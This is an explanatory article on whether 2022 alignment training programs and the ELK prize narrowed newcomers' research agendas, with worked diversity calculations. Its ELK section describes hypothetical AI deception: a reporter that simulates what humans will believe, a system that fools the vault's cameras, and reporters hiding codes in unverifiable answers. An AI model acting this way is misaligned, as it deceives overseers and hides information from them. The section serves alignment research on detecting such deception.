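# Concerns that the 2022 alignment training programs homogenized research agendas

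## Research agendas and what it means for them to converge

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to try to do what their developers and users want. Much of the research concerns systems that do not exist yet, especially artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Researchers worry that such a system could learn the wrong goals in training, hide this, and become too powerful for anyone to correct. Alignment remains unsolved. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

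Few people worked on AI alignment in 2022. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, a survey of the field by Thomas and Eli from that August, listed 24 groups and individual researchers. Many of the groups had fewer than ten people, and the largest alignment teams had about thirty. A program with a few dozen graduates can change what a field that small works on. Several such programs had recently started, and some researchers worried that their graduates were all learning the same ideas.

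That worry raises three separate questions: whether the newcomers' research converged, whether the training caused it to converge, and whether converging was a mistake. A yes to one does not settle the others. For instance, people might converge on a line of research because it is the best one available, in which case converging is not a mistake.

### What counts as an agenda

A research agenda is a line of research with its own account of the alignment problem and its own plan for making progress on it. Three from 2022 give the flavor:

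- Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK), from Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, is the search for a way to train a "reporter" that tells people what an AI believes about the world, even where they cannot check the answer.
- Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley worked on, treats alignment as a game in which human and machine both try to maximize the human's reward but only the human knows what that reward is, so that the machine has a reason to defer.
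- John Wentworth, an independent researcher, was studying natural abstractions, the hypothesis that very different minds settle on similar concepts ("tree", "person"), which might let people point an AI at a concept without defining it exactly.

These are disagreements about what the problem is as well as how to solve it. Thomas, who wrote most of the survey, thought there was about a 95% chance that deep learning (today's dominant method, which trains large neural networks) would scale to AGI. In that case, he thought, the hard part is getting a trained network to "try" to maximize the human's reward, and Russell's game starts after that step. Someone who expected AGI to come from another kind of system could dismiss this objection.

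Two distinctions help sort agendas, though people often confuse them. The first is between conceptual and applied research, which differ in method. In *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, adamShimi (2021) used "conceptual" for work that clears up confusions about things like deception or power-seeking and looks for approaches to the problems it uncovers, mainly through argument and theory. Applied research tests such ideas in experiments and adapts existing fields, especially machine learning, to alignment questions. Shimi meant this as a split between pieces of research, so one person can do both.

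The other distinction concerns what sort of AI the researcher expects. Prosaic alignment, a term Christiano coined, is research that assumes developers will build advanced AI with methods much like today's machine learning. Research can be both conceptual and prosaic. Christiano, for example, assumes ordinary machine learning and reasons about it mostly on paper. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest organizations, made roughly this point in the comments under Shimi's post, where he asked for two axes: prosaic versus novel AI, and whiteboards versus code. He had a practical reason: MIRI had begun software experiments outside the current machine-learning paradigm, and they had no obvious place on a single line from conceptual to applied.

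Shimi also complained about the balance between conceptual and applied research. By his account, MIRI made up nearly the whole field around 2014, and almost all of its work was conceptual. By 2021 applied research had far more people, publications and prestige, because it uses skills that universities teach and produces papers that machine-learning conferences accept. Conceptual research recruited only the few people who had spent long enough reading the Alignment Forum, the field's main discussion site. If he was right, the field had become more varied since 2014 even though conceptual research struggled to recruit. A claim about convergence therefore has to specify a group and a starting date.

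### A field without a paradigm

Researchers in 2022 often called alignment "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that people in the field did not yet agree on its basic questions, methods or standards of success. The idea comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who used it to describe the study of light before Newton. Each writer on optics had to rebuild the subject from its foundations, was fairly free to choose which experiments to discuss, and wrote about as much to answer rival schools as to explain nature.

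Wentworth (2021), in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, thought this fitted alignment very well. The field was trying to solve in advance a problem that had mostly not happened yet, on technology nobody had invented. It lacked answers and, in his view, the right frames for thinking about the questions, so finding those frames was a central part of the job.

There was visible evidence for calling the field pre-paradigmatic. *Disagreements about Alignment* cites public disputes among senior people over the field's foundations: Nate Soares of MIRI arguing that other researchers' plans missed the hard parts of the problem, MIRI's published conversations with its critics, and Christiano's list of where he agreed and disagreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder. By November 2022 the label had also reached introductory material, and *A newcomer's guide to the technical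 AI safety field* presents it to beginners as fact. The label may now fit some parts of the field less well. Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, rejects it for mechanistic interpretability, the large subfield that tries to work out what computations go on inside neural networks.

The label matters because a standard course has a different effect when experts disagree about a field's foundations. Teaching all physics students the same mechanics is rarely controversial, since physicists agree on mechanics and have good reasons to. Without that agreement, a shared course can lead people to adopt one answer out of habit before the evidence has settled the question.

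### The programs and the worry

Six programs matter here:

- AGISF (AGI Safety Fundamentals) was an introductory reading course, designed by the researcher Richard Ngo, that many newcomers took in 2021 and 2022.
- MATS, launched as SERI MATS by the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, paired trainees called scholars with established researchers.
- AI Safety Camp put newcomers into small teams to carry out a research project.
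- PIBBSS, a fellowship, looked to the study of intelligent behavior in biological and social systems for ideas that might help with alignment.
- Refine was a three-month incubator for new conceptual research, which Shimi ran at the alignment company Conjecture from August 2022.
- MLAB, the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp, was an intensive course in machine-learning engineering at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that did applied work.

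Shimi stated the worry clearly in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (July 2022), which he wrote to explain Refine. He argued that almost every attempt to produce new conceptual researchers relied on mentoring by existing ones. Along with skills, newcomers absorbed what he called ontological commitments, which are assumptions about what the problem consists of. These assumptions were hard to notice later and made it difficult to explore very different approaches. He described MATS as a kind of accelerated PhD for established agendas, and thought AGISF was strongly influenced by Ngo's commitments.

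Shimi based this argument on how the programs worked and gave no count of what their graduates went on to study. He was also explaining why the field needed the program he was about to run. He may still be right, but the mechanism he described needs to be checked against what the graduates did.

### Four ways to end up alike

Mentoring is only one route to sameness. There are at least four, and they call for different remedies.

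Wentworth noted that the causes of effective altruism, the charitable movement from which alignment drew many recruits, had attracted mostly undergraduates. He described the common toolkit as programming, some machine learning, and the blog Astral Codex Ten. He warned that anyone whose new idea uses only those tools should not be surprised if somebody has already had it. A program that recruits from this pool starts with people who are already similar.

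*SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (Kidd, Warlop and Oliver Z, 2022) described the ideal applicant as someone who knew the research landscape about as well as a graduate of AGISF. The AGISF syllabus could therefore shape people who never took the course, including those who studied it only to get into the next program.

The same announcement named six mentors for the summer. For the first few months, the organizers were generally more excited about scholars working on a mentor's agenda than on their own. Scholars learn skills from their mentors in that time, but they may also defer to them, adopting a more experienced person's view without examining the reasons for it.

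A prize draws people to one problem, and its rules also reward one kind of answer. Thomas raised the second point about a Center for AI Safety competition to find hidden triggers that make a neural network misbehave. He feared that, to win, contestants would use tricks that work on current models but would fail on AGI.

### Similarity is not yet an effect of training

If a program's graduates all work on two or three agendas, the program may not have influenced their choice. Wentworth quotes Shimi's remark that people who look for an untried direction mostly choose the obvious one, which many others have already tried. If so, newcomers would cluster even without a teacher.

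Thomas is a handy example of the difficulty. He wrote most of the survey while he was a MATS scholar under Wentworth, and in it he calls the study of abstraction a promising direction. Perhaps Wentworth persuaded him. But Kidd and colleagues had asked each mentor to write questions that would pick out candidates the mentor would be happy to work with, and a person who does well on Wentworth's questions may well have liked Wentworth's agenda beforehand. (Thomas was also very excited about ELK and thought well of several other agendas, so whatever happened to him, he did not come out with a single idea.)

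To separate the two explanations, one needs to know what the same people would have worked on without the program. The cleanest way to find out is to admit people by lottery when there are more suitable applicants than places. The organizer records which agenda each applicant favors at the start and checks again a year or two later. If only the admitted group has converged, the program caused it. If both groups have converged equally, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in the applicants or in the appeal of a few obvious ideas.

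MATS selected participants in nearly the opposite way. Its organizers wanted strong filters and said they would rather reject a strong participant than admit a weak one. Without a lottery, the next best method is to compare applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed, but some of those who missed will leave alignment and have no agenda to record. This comparison is also of little use for measuring the effect of the reading, because most people in both groups would already have known the AGISF material.

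Even proof that scholars take on their mentors' agendas would not prove that a cohort has become less varied. Six mentors with six different agendas could each pass theirs on fully to their scholars and still leave the cohort more varied than it was on arrival. Kidd and colleagues hoped for something like this when they said they wanted to support many agendas so that the agendas would not all fail together. Shimi's objection still partly holds, because spreading scholars over six existing agendas does not produce a new one. How much copying mentors makes newcomers alike depends on how many mentors there are and how much they differ from one another.

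### Counting agendas

Simply counting the agendas in a group is a poor way to measure its variety, because an agenda with one person on it counts as much as an agenda with fifty. The effective number of agendas corrects for this. Take the share of people on each agenda, square the shares, add them up, and divide one by the total:

effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

If ten trainees split 7, 1, 1 and 1 over four agendas, the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and their squares add up to 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. One divided by 0.52 is about 1.9, so the group is about as concentrated as one split evenly over two agendas, even though it has four. An even split over four would give 4, and everybody on one agenda would give 1. The sum of squares is the chance that two people drawn at random from the group, with the same person allowed to be drawn twice, work on the same agenda.

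The measure suits alignment because of how researchers were distributed across agendas in 2022. Adam Gleave, a board member of the Fund for Alignment Research, told Thomas and Eli that he saw a small range of agendas at scale, largely interpretability and training models on human feedback, and a long tail of very diverse agendas with one to three people each. In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers, 40 work on one agenda, 40 on another, and the other 20 each have their own. That field has 22 agendas but an effective number of about 3.1.

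The measure's weakness is that it depends on what counts as one agenda. If the seven trainees who share an agenda in the ten-trainee example all do "interpretability", a finer classification might split them 3, 2 and 2 over three agendas that share little beyond the name. The effective number would then rise from 1.9 to 5, even though nobody had changed what they work on.

Real maps of the field differ by as much. Thomas and Eli's survey has 24 rows, while *AI Risk Intro 2*, from September 2022, sorts the work into six broad classes. Most of the 24 rows are organizations or people rather than agendas. DeepMind's single row covers a team with many lines of work, and interpretability appears under Anthropic, Conjecture and Redwood. The boundary of the field is also disputed. A commenter under *Defining alignment research* points out that many interpretability researchers simply want to know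 how neural networks work, and it is not obvious whether a count of alignment agendas should include them.

The formula also treats any two agendas as equally different. Some are correlated bets, which tend to fail together because they share an assumption. Ten people working on ten different prosaic agendas would get the maximum score of 10, but if AGI turned out to need methods very different from today's, many of those agendas might fail at once.

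The figure is also noisy in groups this small. Moving one of the seven trainees to a smaller agenda raises it from 1.9 to 2.4. It is therefore most useful for comparing groups of similar size, such as admitted and rejected applicants, using a list of agendas fixed before anyone looks at the results.

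## Entering the field through a shared course and a few mentors, 2021 to 2022

In 2020 the usual advice for learning about alignment was to read everything on the Alignment Forum and talk to researchers. The forum mixed important posts with half-finished ideas, and newcomers had no good way to tell them apart. Researchers had little time to explain the basics, and mostly confident people asked them. Each reader built their own understanding of the field from scratch, much as Kuhn said early writers on optics did.

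AGISF grew out of a reading group in Cambridge, England, where newcomers could not follow the discussion and did not come back. In November 2020 Dewi Erwan, a local organizer, discussed this with Ngo, who offered to put together a syllabus. To prepare them to teach it themselves, ten leaders of AI safety groups from around the world took the course in early 2021, half in a group led by Ngo and half in one led by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at MIRI.

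Erwan expected about 50 applicants when he opened the course to the public that summer. He got about 260 and accepted 168, with 28 volunteers to lead the discussions. That round had more than five times as many people as the largest alignment team of 2022. About 120 participants attended at least three quarters of the sessions.

### Which agendas got a week

Participants read for about two hours a week and then met for 90 minutes in groups of about five. Ngo devoted roughly the first half of the course to the reasons for worrying about AGI and the second half to proposed solutions. He revised the syllabus between rounds. The table compares the version for the January to March 2022 round with the one in use at the end of that year.

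| Week | Early 2022 | Late 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Artificial general intelligence | The same |
| 2 | Goals and misalignment | The same |
| 3 | Threat models and types of solutions | The same |
| 4 | Learning from humans | The same |
| 5 | Decomposing tasks for outer alignment | Decomposing tasks for better supervision |
| 6 | Other paradigms: interpretability and MIRI's mathematical work | Interpretability |
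| 7 | AI governance | Agent foundations, AI governance and careers |
| 8 | Participants' own projects | The same |

Week 4 covers ways to train an AI on human behavior or human judgments, such as having people compare its answers and rewarding it for the kind they prefer. Such comparisons stop working when people can no longer tell which answer is better, so week 5 covers methods for that situation, including breaking a task into pieces small enough for a person to check and debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides of a question and a human picks the winner. Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* introduced these methods as the field's most prominent research directions. Prominence is a fair reason to include them in an introductory course, though selecting on that basis favors whatever is already popular.

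Agent foundations, MIRI's attempt to describe mathematically how an AI relates to the world it is part of, became a less central part of the course. It took up half of week 6 in early 2022 and a third of week 7 by the end of the year. In early 2023, when Reynolds took the course and wrote *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, it was an optional replacement for the governance week. Participants who chose it had about 100 minutes of reading on the topic, more than before, while the rest had none. By fall 2025, TAISI, an AI safety group in Toronto, was teaching a near-copy of the course's current syllabus that had no agent foundations week.

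Several other agendas never had a week of their own. Russell's cooperative inverse reinforcement learning was among the main ideas of week 4 in early 2022, but by late 2022 Ngo had moved it to the optional further readings. He added a note that its promise on tasks people cannot evaluate depends on implausibly accurate models of how irrational people are. Research on AI built like a human brain was also optional, as was infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how to reason when none of your hypotheses fully describes the world. ELK was the last optional reading of the interpretability week, and Ngo also suggested it as a project. Wentworth's natural abstractions are not on any of the weekly lists.

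Reading times give a rough idea of how the course balanced research approaches. In the late 2022 version, the core readings take 70 minutes for learning from humans (plus one full paper of the participant's choice), 110 for decomposing tasks, 95 for interpretability and 25 to 30 for agent foundations. If these are four separate approaches and minutes are used as a proxy for people, the effective number of approaches is about 3.4, fairly close to the maximum of four. But the first three all assume that developers will build AGI with something like today's neural networks. If they are counted as a single prosaic approach, the effective number falls to about 1.2.

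Christiano also clearly influenced the course. He is a named author of at least six of the 16 core readings in weeks 3 to 5, and Ngo took the division between weeks 4 and 5 from Christiano's map of the field. This gives some support to Shimi's complaint that the course reflected its designer's commitments, although Christiano held many of these commitments before Ngo did.

The course offered several plans for solving alignment but a narrower account of the problem. In week 2, everyone learned that a developer can reward the wrong thing, that a system can learn the wrong goal even from the right reward, and that most goals give an AI reason to seek power. A student could finish the course unsure which plan to favor and still have picked up most of this view of the problem.

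Ngo tried to counter this. One of his discussion questions for week 3 pointed out that most of the readings so far assumed deep learning, and asked whether that was reasonable. The further readings included Yudkowsky's long argument that alignment is likely to fail, followed by Christiano's reply. For the final project, he wanted people to go beyond discussing existing ideas. He also warned readers of *Alignment 201 curriculum*, the follow-up course he released in October 2022, not to assume that the field agreed on the usefulness of any research direction. It is hard to know how much effect a warning like that has. A student with two hours for the core readings may well skip the optional ones, which contained most of the dissent.

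### What participants took from it

The organizers surveyed participants after the summer 2021 round, and 83 replied. On average they put their chance of a career in AI safety at 68%, and recalled that it had been 57.5% before the course. So the typical respondent was already leaning that way, and the course gave a modest push. Discussion leaders thought that 1.5 people per group were at least 80% likely to make a career of it. With 33 groups, that would be about 50 people from one summer. (Only 15 of the 28 leaders answered, so this is a guess built on guesses.)

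None of this measures convergence, since the published results do not show which agendas participants favored before or after the course. One participant said the course had moved them toward seeing the importance of "OpenAI-style safety research, as opposed to MIRI style". A critic would predict this shift, but the evidence is a single anonymous comment that the organizers selected.

In other feedback, participants often said they were still confused about inner and outer alignment, iterated amplification and debate, which were some of the main ideas on the syllabus. This suggests that the cohort had not fully absorbed one view of the problem, although people can repeat a view's vocabulary without understanding it, which is perhaps worse.

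The syllabus also reached well beyond the people who enrolled. In October 2023, the Centre for Effective Altruism still listed Ngo's curriculum first among its AI safety resources for discussion groups.

### One mentor, then seven

MATS began as a trial in late 2021, with Hubinger as its only mentor. The organizers found trainees by asking AGISF's discussion leaders to recommend promising participants, whom they then interviewed. For six weeks the trainees worked ten hours a week through Hubinger's reading list. Each also wrote a post that reworked and extended an earlier piece of research from a set Hubinger had chosen. The organizers expected 10 to 15 posts, so there were probably about that many trainees. Hubinger judged the results, and trainees who passed could spend two months on a problem from his list of problems.

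The pilot left very little room for variety, as almost any program with one mentor would. The organizers already planned to add more mentors. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, soon recommended grants of $195,000 for the first round and, as it later recorded, $1,008,127 for the second.

The second round, in summer 2022, was open to applicants in general. The six mentors in the April announcement were Hubinger, Wentworth, Alex Gray, Beth Barnes, Leo Gao and Stuart Armstrong. Kidd and colleagues planned it in three stages:

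- For four weeks in June, scholars would read about one research agenda and discuss it online, for about ten hours a week.
- For two weeks in July, each scholar would work with a mentor on a "research sprint" to see whether the two suited each other.
- For eight weeks from late July, those who got through would do research full-time in Berkeley.

The plan was to pay scholars $6,000 for finishing the first two stages and $16,000 for the third, and to cover their housing and office space. The program that ran was slightly different. By MATS's count, it had 31 scholars and seven mentors, with five weeks online before the eight in Berkeley.

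Scholars had to commit to an agenda early because they chose a mentor when they applied. Each mentor had separate selection questions, so applying to several took more work. A commenter under the announcement worried that a student who gave up other summer plans could be dropped after one bad sprint, and proposed two or three shorter sprints with different mentors, like the rotations in some PhD programs. The proposal was meant to make applying less risky, but it would also have let scholars try more than one agenda before settling on one.

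### Many agendas, but a mentor's first

The organizers wanted to support many research agendas to "decorrelate failure", but they also preferred to start scholars on a mentor's agenda. These aims seem to conflict, but a varied enough set of mentors can reconcile them.

The organizers also had a practical reason for starting scholars on the mentors' work. They thought mentor time was their scarcest resource. Scholars who acted as research assistants might save mentors some time in return, whereas a scholar with a strange new idea would use it up. Mentors could leave whenever they liked, and the organizers promised to be very flexible about how each wanted to work, so it would have been hard to ask mentors to supervise projects they thought were hopeless.

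Kidd and colleagues hoped scholars would eventually become researchers who could pursue original agendas and mentor others, which would also ease the shortage of mentors. But if the new mentors mostly teach the agendas they were taught, the program can keep growing without adding any new ones. The plan depends on scholars developing their own agendas at some point, and the April announcement does not explain what would prompt them to do so.

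### How mentors' places decide the topics

If scholars work on their mentors' agendas, applicants' preferences may have little effect on what the cohort studies. For example, a program might have three mentors, one each in interpretability, debate and agent foundations, with four places each. Sixty people apply, many of them to more than one mentor. Forty prefer interpretability, 15 debate and five agent foundations, so the effective number of agendas among the applicants is about 1.9. If every mentor finds four suitable people, the effective number among the scholars is 3.

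If the preferences are reversed, so that 40 people want agent foundations and five want interpretability, the scholars still split 4, 4 and 4. But if the interpretability mentor takes ten people and the other two take one each, the effective number of agendas drops to 1.4 with the same applicants. In either case, someone who hoped to work on a fourth agenda has to switch or stay out.

Applicants' preferences affect the split again when a mentor cannot fill every place. If the agent foundations mentor finds only two good applicants, the split becomes 4, 4 and 2, and the effective number is 2.8. MATS was selective enough for this to happen.

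The same arithmetic puts a ceiling on each round of MATS, if each mentor counts as one agenda. With only Hubinger, it was 1. With seven mentors it was 7, and an even split of the 31 scholars would have come close to that. Had one popular mentor taken 13 of them and the other six taken three each, it would have been 4.3. Mentors who shared an agenda would lower the figure further. (Hubinger's list of problems could count as several agendas on a finer classification, which would raise it.)

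On this measure, MATS made more variety possible as it grew. The announcement for the next round, in September 2022, named 17 mentors, including Ngo and Vanessa Kosoy. Kosoy works on infra-Bayesianism, which was only an optional reading in AGISF but now had a mentor looking for recruits. The organizers also let people apply with their own proposals, though they warned that it would probably be harder to get in that way.

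The ceiling doesn't account for what the scholars would have done without the program, and there is little testimony about that. One exception comes from Thomas Larsen, who wrote most of the August 2022 survey. Quoted in MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, he estimates that he learned more than three times as fast as he would have without the program. He would otherwise have studied infra-Bayesianism by himself, because he liked math and had no view of his own about which parts of alignment mattered.

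By Larsen's own account, MATS moved him away from a rare agenda. If this happened often, the program reduced the variety of research agendas even with diverse mentors. But his reason for choosing the rare agenda was not a good one, and he thinks the change improved his research. The quotation comes from a page meant to attract applicants, so his approval is unsurprising. The detail about infra-Bayesianism is more useful evidence, since MATS had no obvious reason to include it.

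### The danger of reading first

Larsen also warned newcomers about this kind of influence. In September 2022 he and Akash, another writer on the forum, published a list of seven traps they often saw new alignment researchers fall into. The first was believing you must catch up on the literature before you can contribute. They thought many people find it easier to come up with certain kinds of new ideas before reading it, because other people's framing of a problem is hard to ignore once you know it.

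Two of the other traps describe what critics feared from a shared course and from mentoring. The first was treating an authority's model as fact. Larsen and Akash gave the example of a newcomer who hears that the problem divides into "inner" and "outer" alignment and tries to solve each half, without noticing that the division is itself someone's claim. AGISF taught that division in week 2. The second trap was working on an agenda handed over by a senior researcher without understanding how it would help solve alignment as a whole. The examples were infra-Bayesianism and the "circuits" approach to interpretability, so Larsen and Akash evidently thought that deference could lead people to unpopular agendas too.

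Their remedy was to attempt the entire problem early on by proposing a solution, finding out how it breaks, patching it and repeating. They expected the practice to be useful even though the solutions would be bad. They admitted that each piece of advice could be taken too far. The list is based on what the two of them had noticed. It includes no data on how often people fell into the traps or whether people who read less had better ideas.

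They also did not want newcomers to skip the reading altogether. In *Leveling Up*, Akash, who posts as Orpheus16 (2023), collected his advice for junior researchers. He put the traps first and referred readers to AGISF and its sequel to learn about the field.

Larsen and Akash claimed that a person could get near the frontier of alignment in six months to a year, and they advised against spending years on degrees in math or computer science. In the comments, one person asked whether this would just produce people who resembled the existing researchers, able to discuss current work but not to step outside it. On this view, a long education in another subject protects people from a field's habits, and the shortcut removes that protection. Another commenter thought that people with established careers in other fields would be less likely to defer, but the median age of AGISF's summer 2021 respondents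 was 24.

### The case for a common start

The organizers of AGISF wanted participants to have a shared framework. They argued that people can build on or attack each other's ideas only if they have some vocabulary in common, and that a published syllabus gives critics something definite to criticize. Before the course, a newcomer who objected to debate as a safety method might never have found the earlier papers on its problems, but after week 5 they would have read at least one. A participant from summer 2021 said that without the course, fear of having missed some existing argument would have kept them following links instead of writing.

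Some people in the field had objected that good candidates could find the material for themselves. The organizers agreed that someone willing to read through years of forum posts and work out the problem from first principles was probably a promising researcher. But this took a lot of time, and such a person might still miss the most important ideas. If the objectors were right about who makes a good researcher, an easier way in may also have changed what sort of person entered the field, separately from any effect the readings had on them.

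MATS is defended as a way to build skill. Kidd and colleagues believed that working one-to-one with a mentor was the best and fastest way to learn alignment theory, and that many people would learn less well from a reading list alone. Most sciences train researchers on the same belief. A PhD student usually starts on a problem the supervisor cares about, because choosing a good problem is harder than making progress on a given one, and much of what a supervisor knows about choosing has never been written down. The comparison with PhD training is weaker in a field without agreed foundations, where the student may be adopting the mentor's side of an unresolved argument.

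Even so, a first project does not have to be a permanent commitment. Johannes Treutlein, a MATS scholar under Hubinger in summer 2022, says it would have been harder to get into Hubinger's projects without the program. He co-authored a paper on the risks of using predictive models, with Hubinger as a lead author, and published a follow-up on how to reward a predictor for honesty when its predictions affect the outcome. He then started a PhD at CHAI, the Berkeley center that Russell founded.

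## The Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize, December 2021 to early 2022

Newcomers could also try conceptual research without a course or a mentor by entering a contest. In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), then just Christiano and Mark Xu, published a long report on the ELK problem. In January ARC offered cash for ideas that might solve the problem. For the next six weeks ELK was one of the main things alignment people in Berkeley talked about, and some of them held weekend retreats on it.

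### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked readers to imagine a vault that protects a diamond. The vault's defenses are too complicated for a person to operate, so the owner trains an AI to do it. The core of this AI is a predictor, a model that takes some footage from the vault's camera and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would show next. The system uses the predictor to test many sequences. People, or a model trained on their judgments, rate how good the predicted footage looks, and the system carries out the sequence with the best-looking footage.

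The diamond can look safe on camera when it is gone, because a plan might leave a fake on the pedestal or feed the camera a false picture. If the predictor correctly forecasts the footage from such a plan, its internal calculations must contain information about the trick. This information is the "latent knowledge" in the name. The owner would reject the plan if they had it, but the footage doesn't show it. Extra cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues did not want safety to depend on staying ahead of a system that was in effect searching for ways to fool them.

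Their starting idea was to add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People cannot supply correct answers about tricks they cannot detect, so the developer trains the reporter on simple cases, where people are sure what happened, and hopes it will also answer truthfully in hard ones.

Two very different reporters would do equally well in that training:

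- The direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, for instance, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it lies inside the vault.
- The human simulator takes the predicted footage, works out what a person watching it would believe, and gives that as its answer.

In simple cases the person is right, so the translator and the simulator give the same answers. When a plan involves hacking the camera, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe. The owner can't find out which one they have by asking it. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that a system that gives whatever answer people will believe will also claim to be honest.

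Training may even favor the simulator. If the people who label the examples sometimes make mistakes, the simulator scores better by copying those mistakes. It may also be simpler than the translator, because translation can get harder as the predictor grows, while the simulator only needs a model of how people draw conclusions, which stays the same size.

### Builder and breaker

ARC worked on the problem as a game between two roles. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a situation in which that training could produce a bad reporter, including how the predictor works inside and what the bad reporter does instead of translating. The builder can argue that the situation is impossible or inconsistent. If that argument fails, the proposal fails too, even if the situation is very unlikely, and the builder has to start again.

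In one round, the builder tries to get better training data. Suppose the camera has 100 software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. A trusted human operator attacks the camera through vulnerability 9 and then labels the footage, knowing what really happened. An observer who only thinks of vulnerabilities 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the answer wrong and loses points, while the direct translator gets it right.

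The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more careful observer who checks for all 100. This reporter matches the operator's labels about as well as the translator does, so training still cannot distinguish the two. But the vault's AI might attack by exploiting some fact about transistors that no human knows, and this reporter would then answer that nothing is wrong.

The builder can also propose that AI assistants teach people about transistors. The breaker answers that training a network to predict may uncover facts more efficiently than any process people can follow, so people would fall behind again. The builder can instead propose that people adopt the best predictive model outright. The breaker replies that this model may not contain anything corresponding to "diamond", so people could no longer use it to label the examples. Christiano and colleagues concluded that better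 data would not be enough by itself. A solution also had to make training select the translator even when both reporters give the same answers.

They insisted on the worst case because a method that works on AI of human ability might stop working soon after AI passes that level, with no time left to find another. They also thought this approach sped up research, since they could check an idea against a very simple imaginary case instead of waiting for an experiment.

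The game is easy to pick up, and Wentworth later used it in training new researchers. It also comes with a view of what counts as progress, in which a single case that breaks a proposal is enough to reject it, even if the proposal would probably have worked. One entrant later objected to this and preferred to rank proposals by how much they were likely to reduce the danger. A commenter on the results thought that a solution had to assume something about how the model is structured, and that demanding one for every possible model ruled out the best options. People who learned conceptual research by playing the game were therefore adopting a disputed view of progress, which is an example of what Shimi called ontological commitments.

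### The contest and its winners

In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC offered at least $5,000 for a training method that survived every counterexample it had already published. The method did not have to solve ELK, as long as breaking it required a new counterexample. ARC offered $50,000 for a proposal it had not considered that either looked promising enough or required a new idea to break. The deadline was February 15.

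ARC also told entrants that it suspected better data alone could not solve ELK, and that it was most interested in methods that took account of a model's internal structure. It would hold proposals that relied on rewarding or penalizing behavior to a higher standard.

ARC judged an early batch of proposals in January. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that it received 30 distinct proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 in total. ARC counted eight winners, though the list has only seven different names, one of which appears on two awards. The largest award, $20,000, went to Sam Marks.

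ARC received 197 proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, it gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, but nobody won the $50,000 prize.

This was a large response for the field. The earlier AI Alignment Prize rewarded good alignment work in general, and its four rounds drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries, according to *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*. ARC received about twice as many entries as all four rounds combined, on a single problem, in about six weeks.

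### What the entrants came up with

The most popular idea was to reward the reporter when a second AI used its answers to succeed at a task, most often guessing the predictor's internal state. An honest account of the vault should be a simple and efficient way to pass on information, so this reward might favor the direct translator.

The first counterexample is that the reporter could hide information in its choice of words. It could use two synonyms to mean different things, even though a human would read them the same way. Entrants dealt with this by limiting the reporter to a few possible answers, or by requiring its answers to be consistent with one another.

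ARC then imagined a reporter that hides a code in its answers about facts nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Those answers can vary freely without contradicting the reporter's other answers. If people cannot tell whether someone has tampered with the camera, the answer to that question can become part of the code too. ARC thought this counterexample required a new pessimistic assumption about the world, so it awarded prizes to proposals that reached it.

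Krakovna, Varma and Kumar described one of these winning proposals in *ELK contest submission*. They suggested penalizing needless variation in the reporter's answers, but agreed that this would not stop hidden codes in general.

ARC grouped the winners under six strategies and gave at least one counterexample to each strategy. The list of named winners has 29 entries, some with more than one author.

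| Strategy | Winning entries | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Make the reporter useful to another AI | 16 | The reporter hides a code in answers people cannot check |
| Penalize the reporter for using too many parts of the predictor | 6 | Working out what a human will believe can take fewer parts than working out the truth |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | 3 | The predictor acquires a new way of modeling the world, and simulating a human is the easiest way to report on it |
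| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | 2 | The best compression may keep only what a human would believe |
| Require similar answers when the predictor's state is similar | 1 | A tiny internal change, like adding the word "not", can stand for a big change in the world |
| Use the reporter to edit the predictor's state, then check that its other answers still make sense | 1 | The reporter leaves itself a signal that describes the edit, and answers to match |

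Two further groups of proposals earned only honorable mentions. The first group proposed rewarding answers that vary with what is happening in the vault, since a hacked camera can show the same picture in many different situations. A reporter could satisfy this by choosing at random among the scenarios that fit the footage, a counterexample ARC had already listed. The second group tried to detect a human simulator by checking whether its workings help another model predict human behavior. ARC replied that a simulator could be scrambled so thoroughly that no such check would recognize it.

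### How alike the proposals were

Most submissions took approaches that ARC had already considered, and ARC wrote that it had "underestimated how much convergence there would be amongst different proposals." The main families of approaches covered about 90% of the submissions.

The effective number of strategies, calculated as it was earlier for agendas, is about 2.7 for the 29 winning entries, which split 16, 6, 3, 2, 1 and 1. The figure is rough because it leaves out the 165 proposals that won no prize and depends on ARC's categories. ARC grouped proposals largely by the counterexample that defeated them, so two quite different ideas with the same weakness could be in the same category.

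Entrants reacted differently to the sorting. In *ELK sub: note-taking in internal rollouts*, one called the label on his proposal fair and agreed that hidden codes were its biggest flaw. Another argued at length under the results that ARC had misread his proposal. ARC replied that it might have, and that his version looked more promising than the proposals that hidden codes could defeat, but then sketched a different counterexample.

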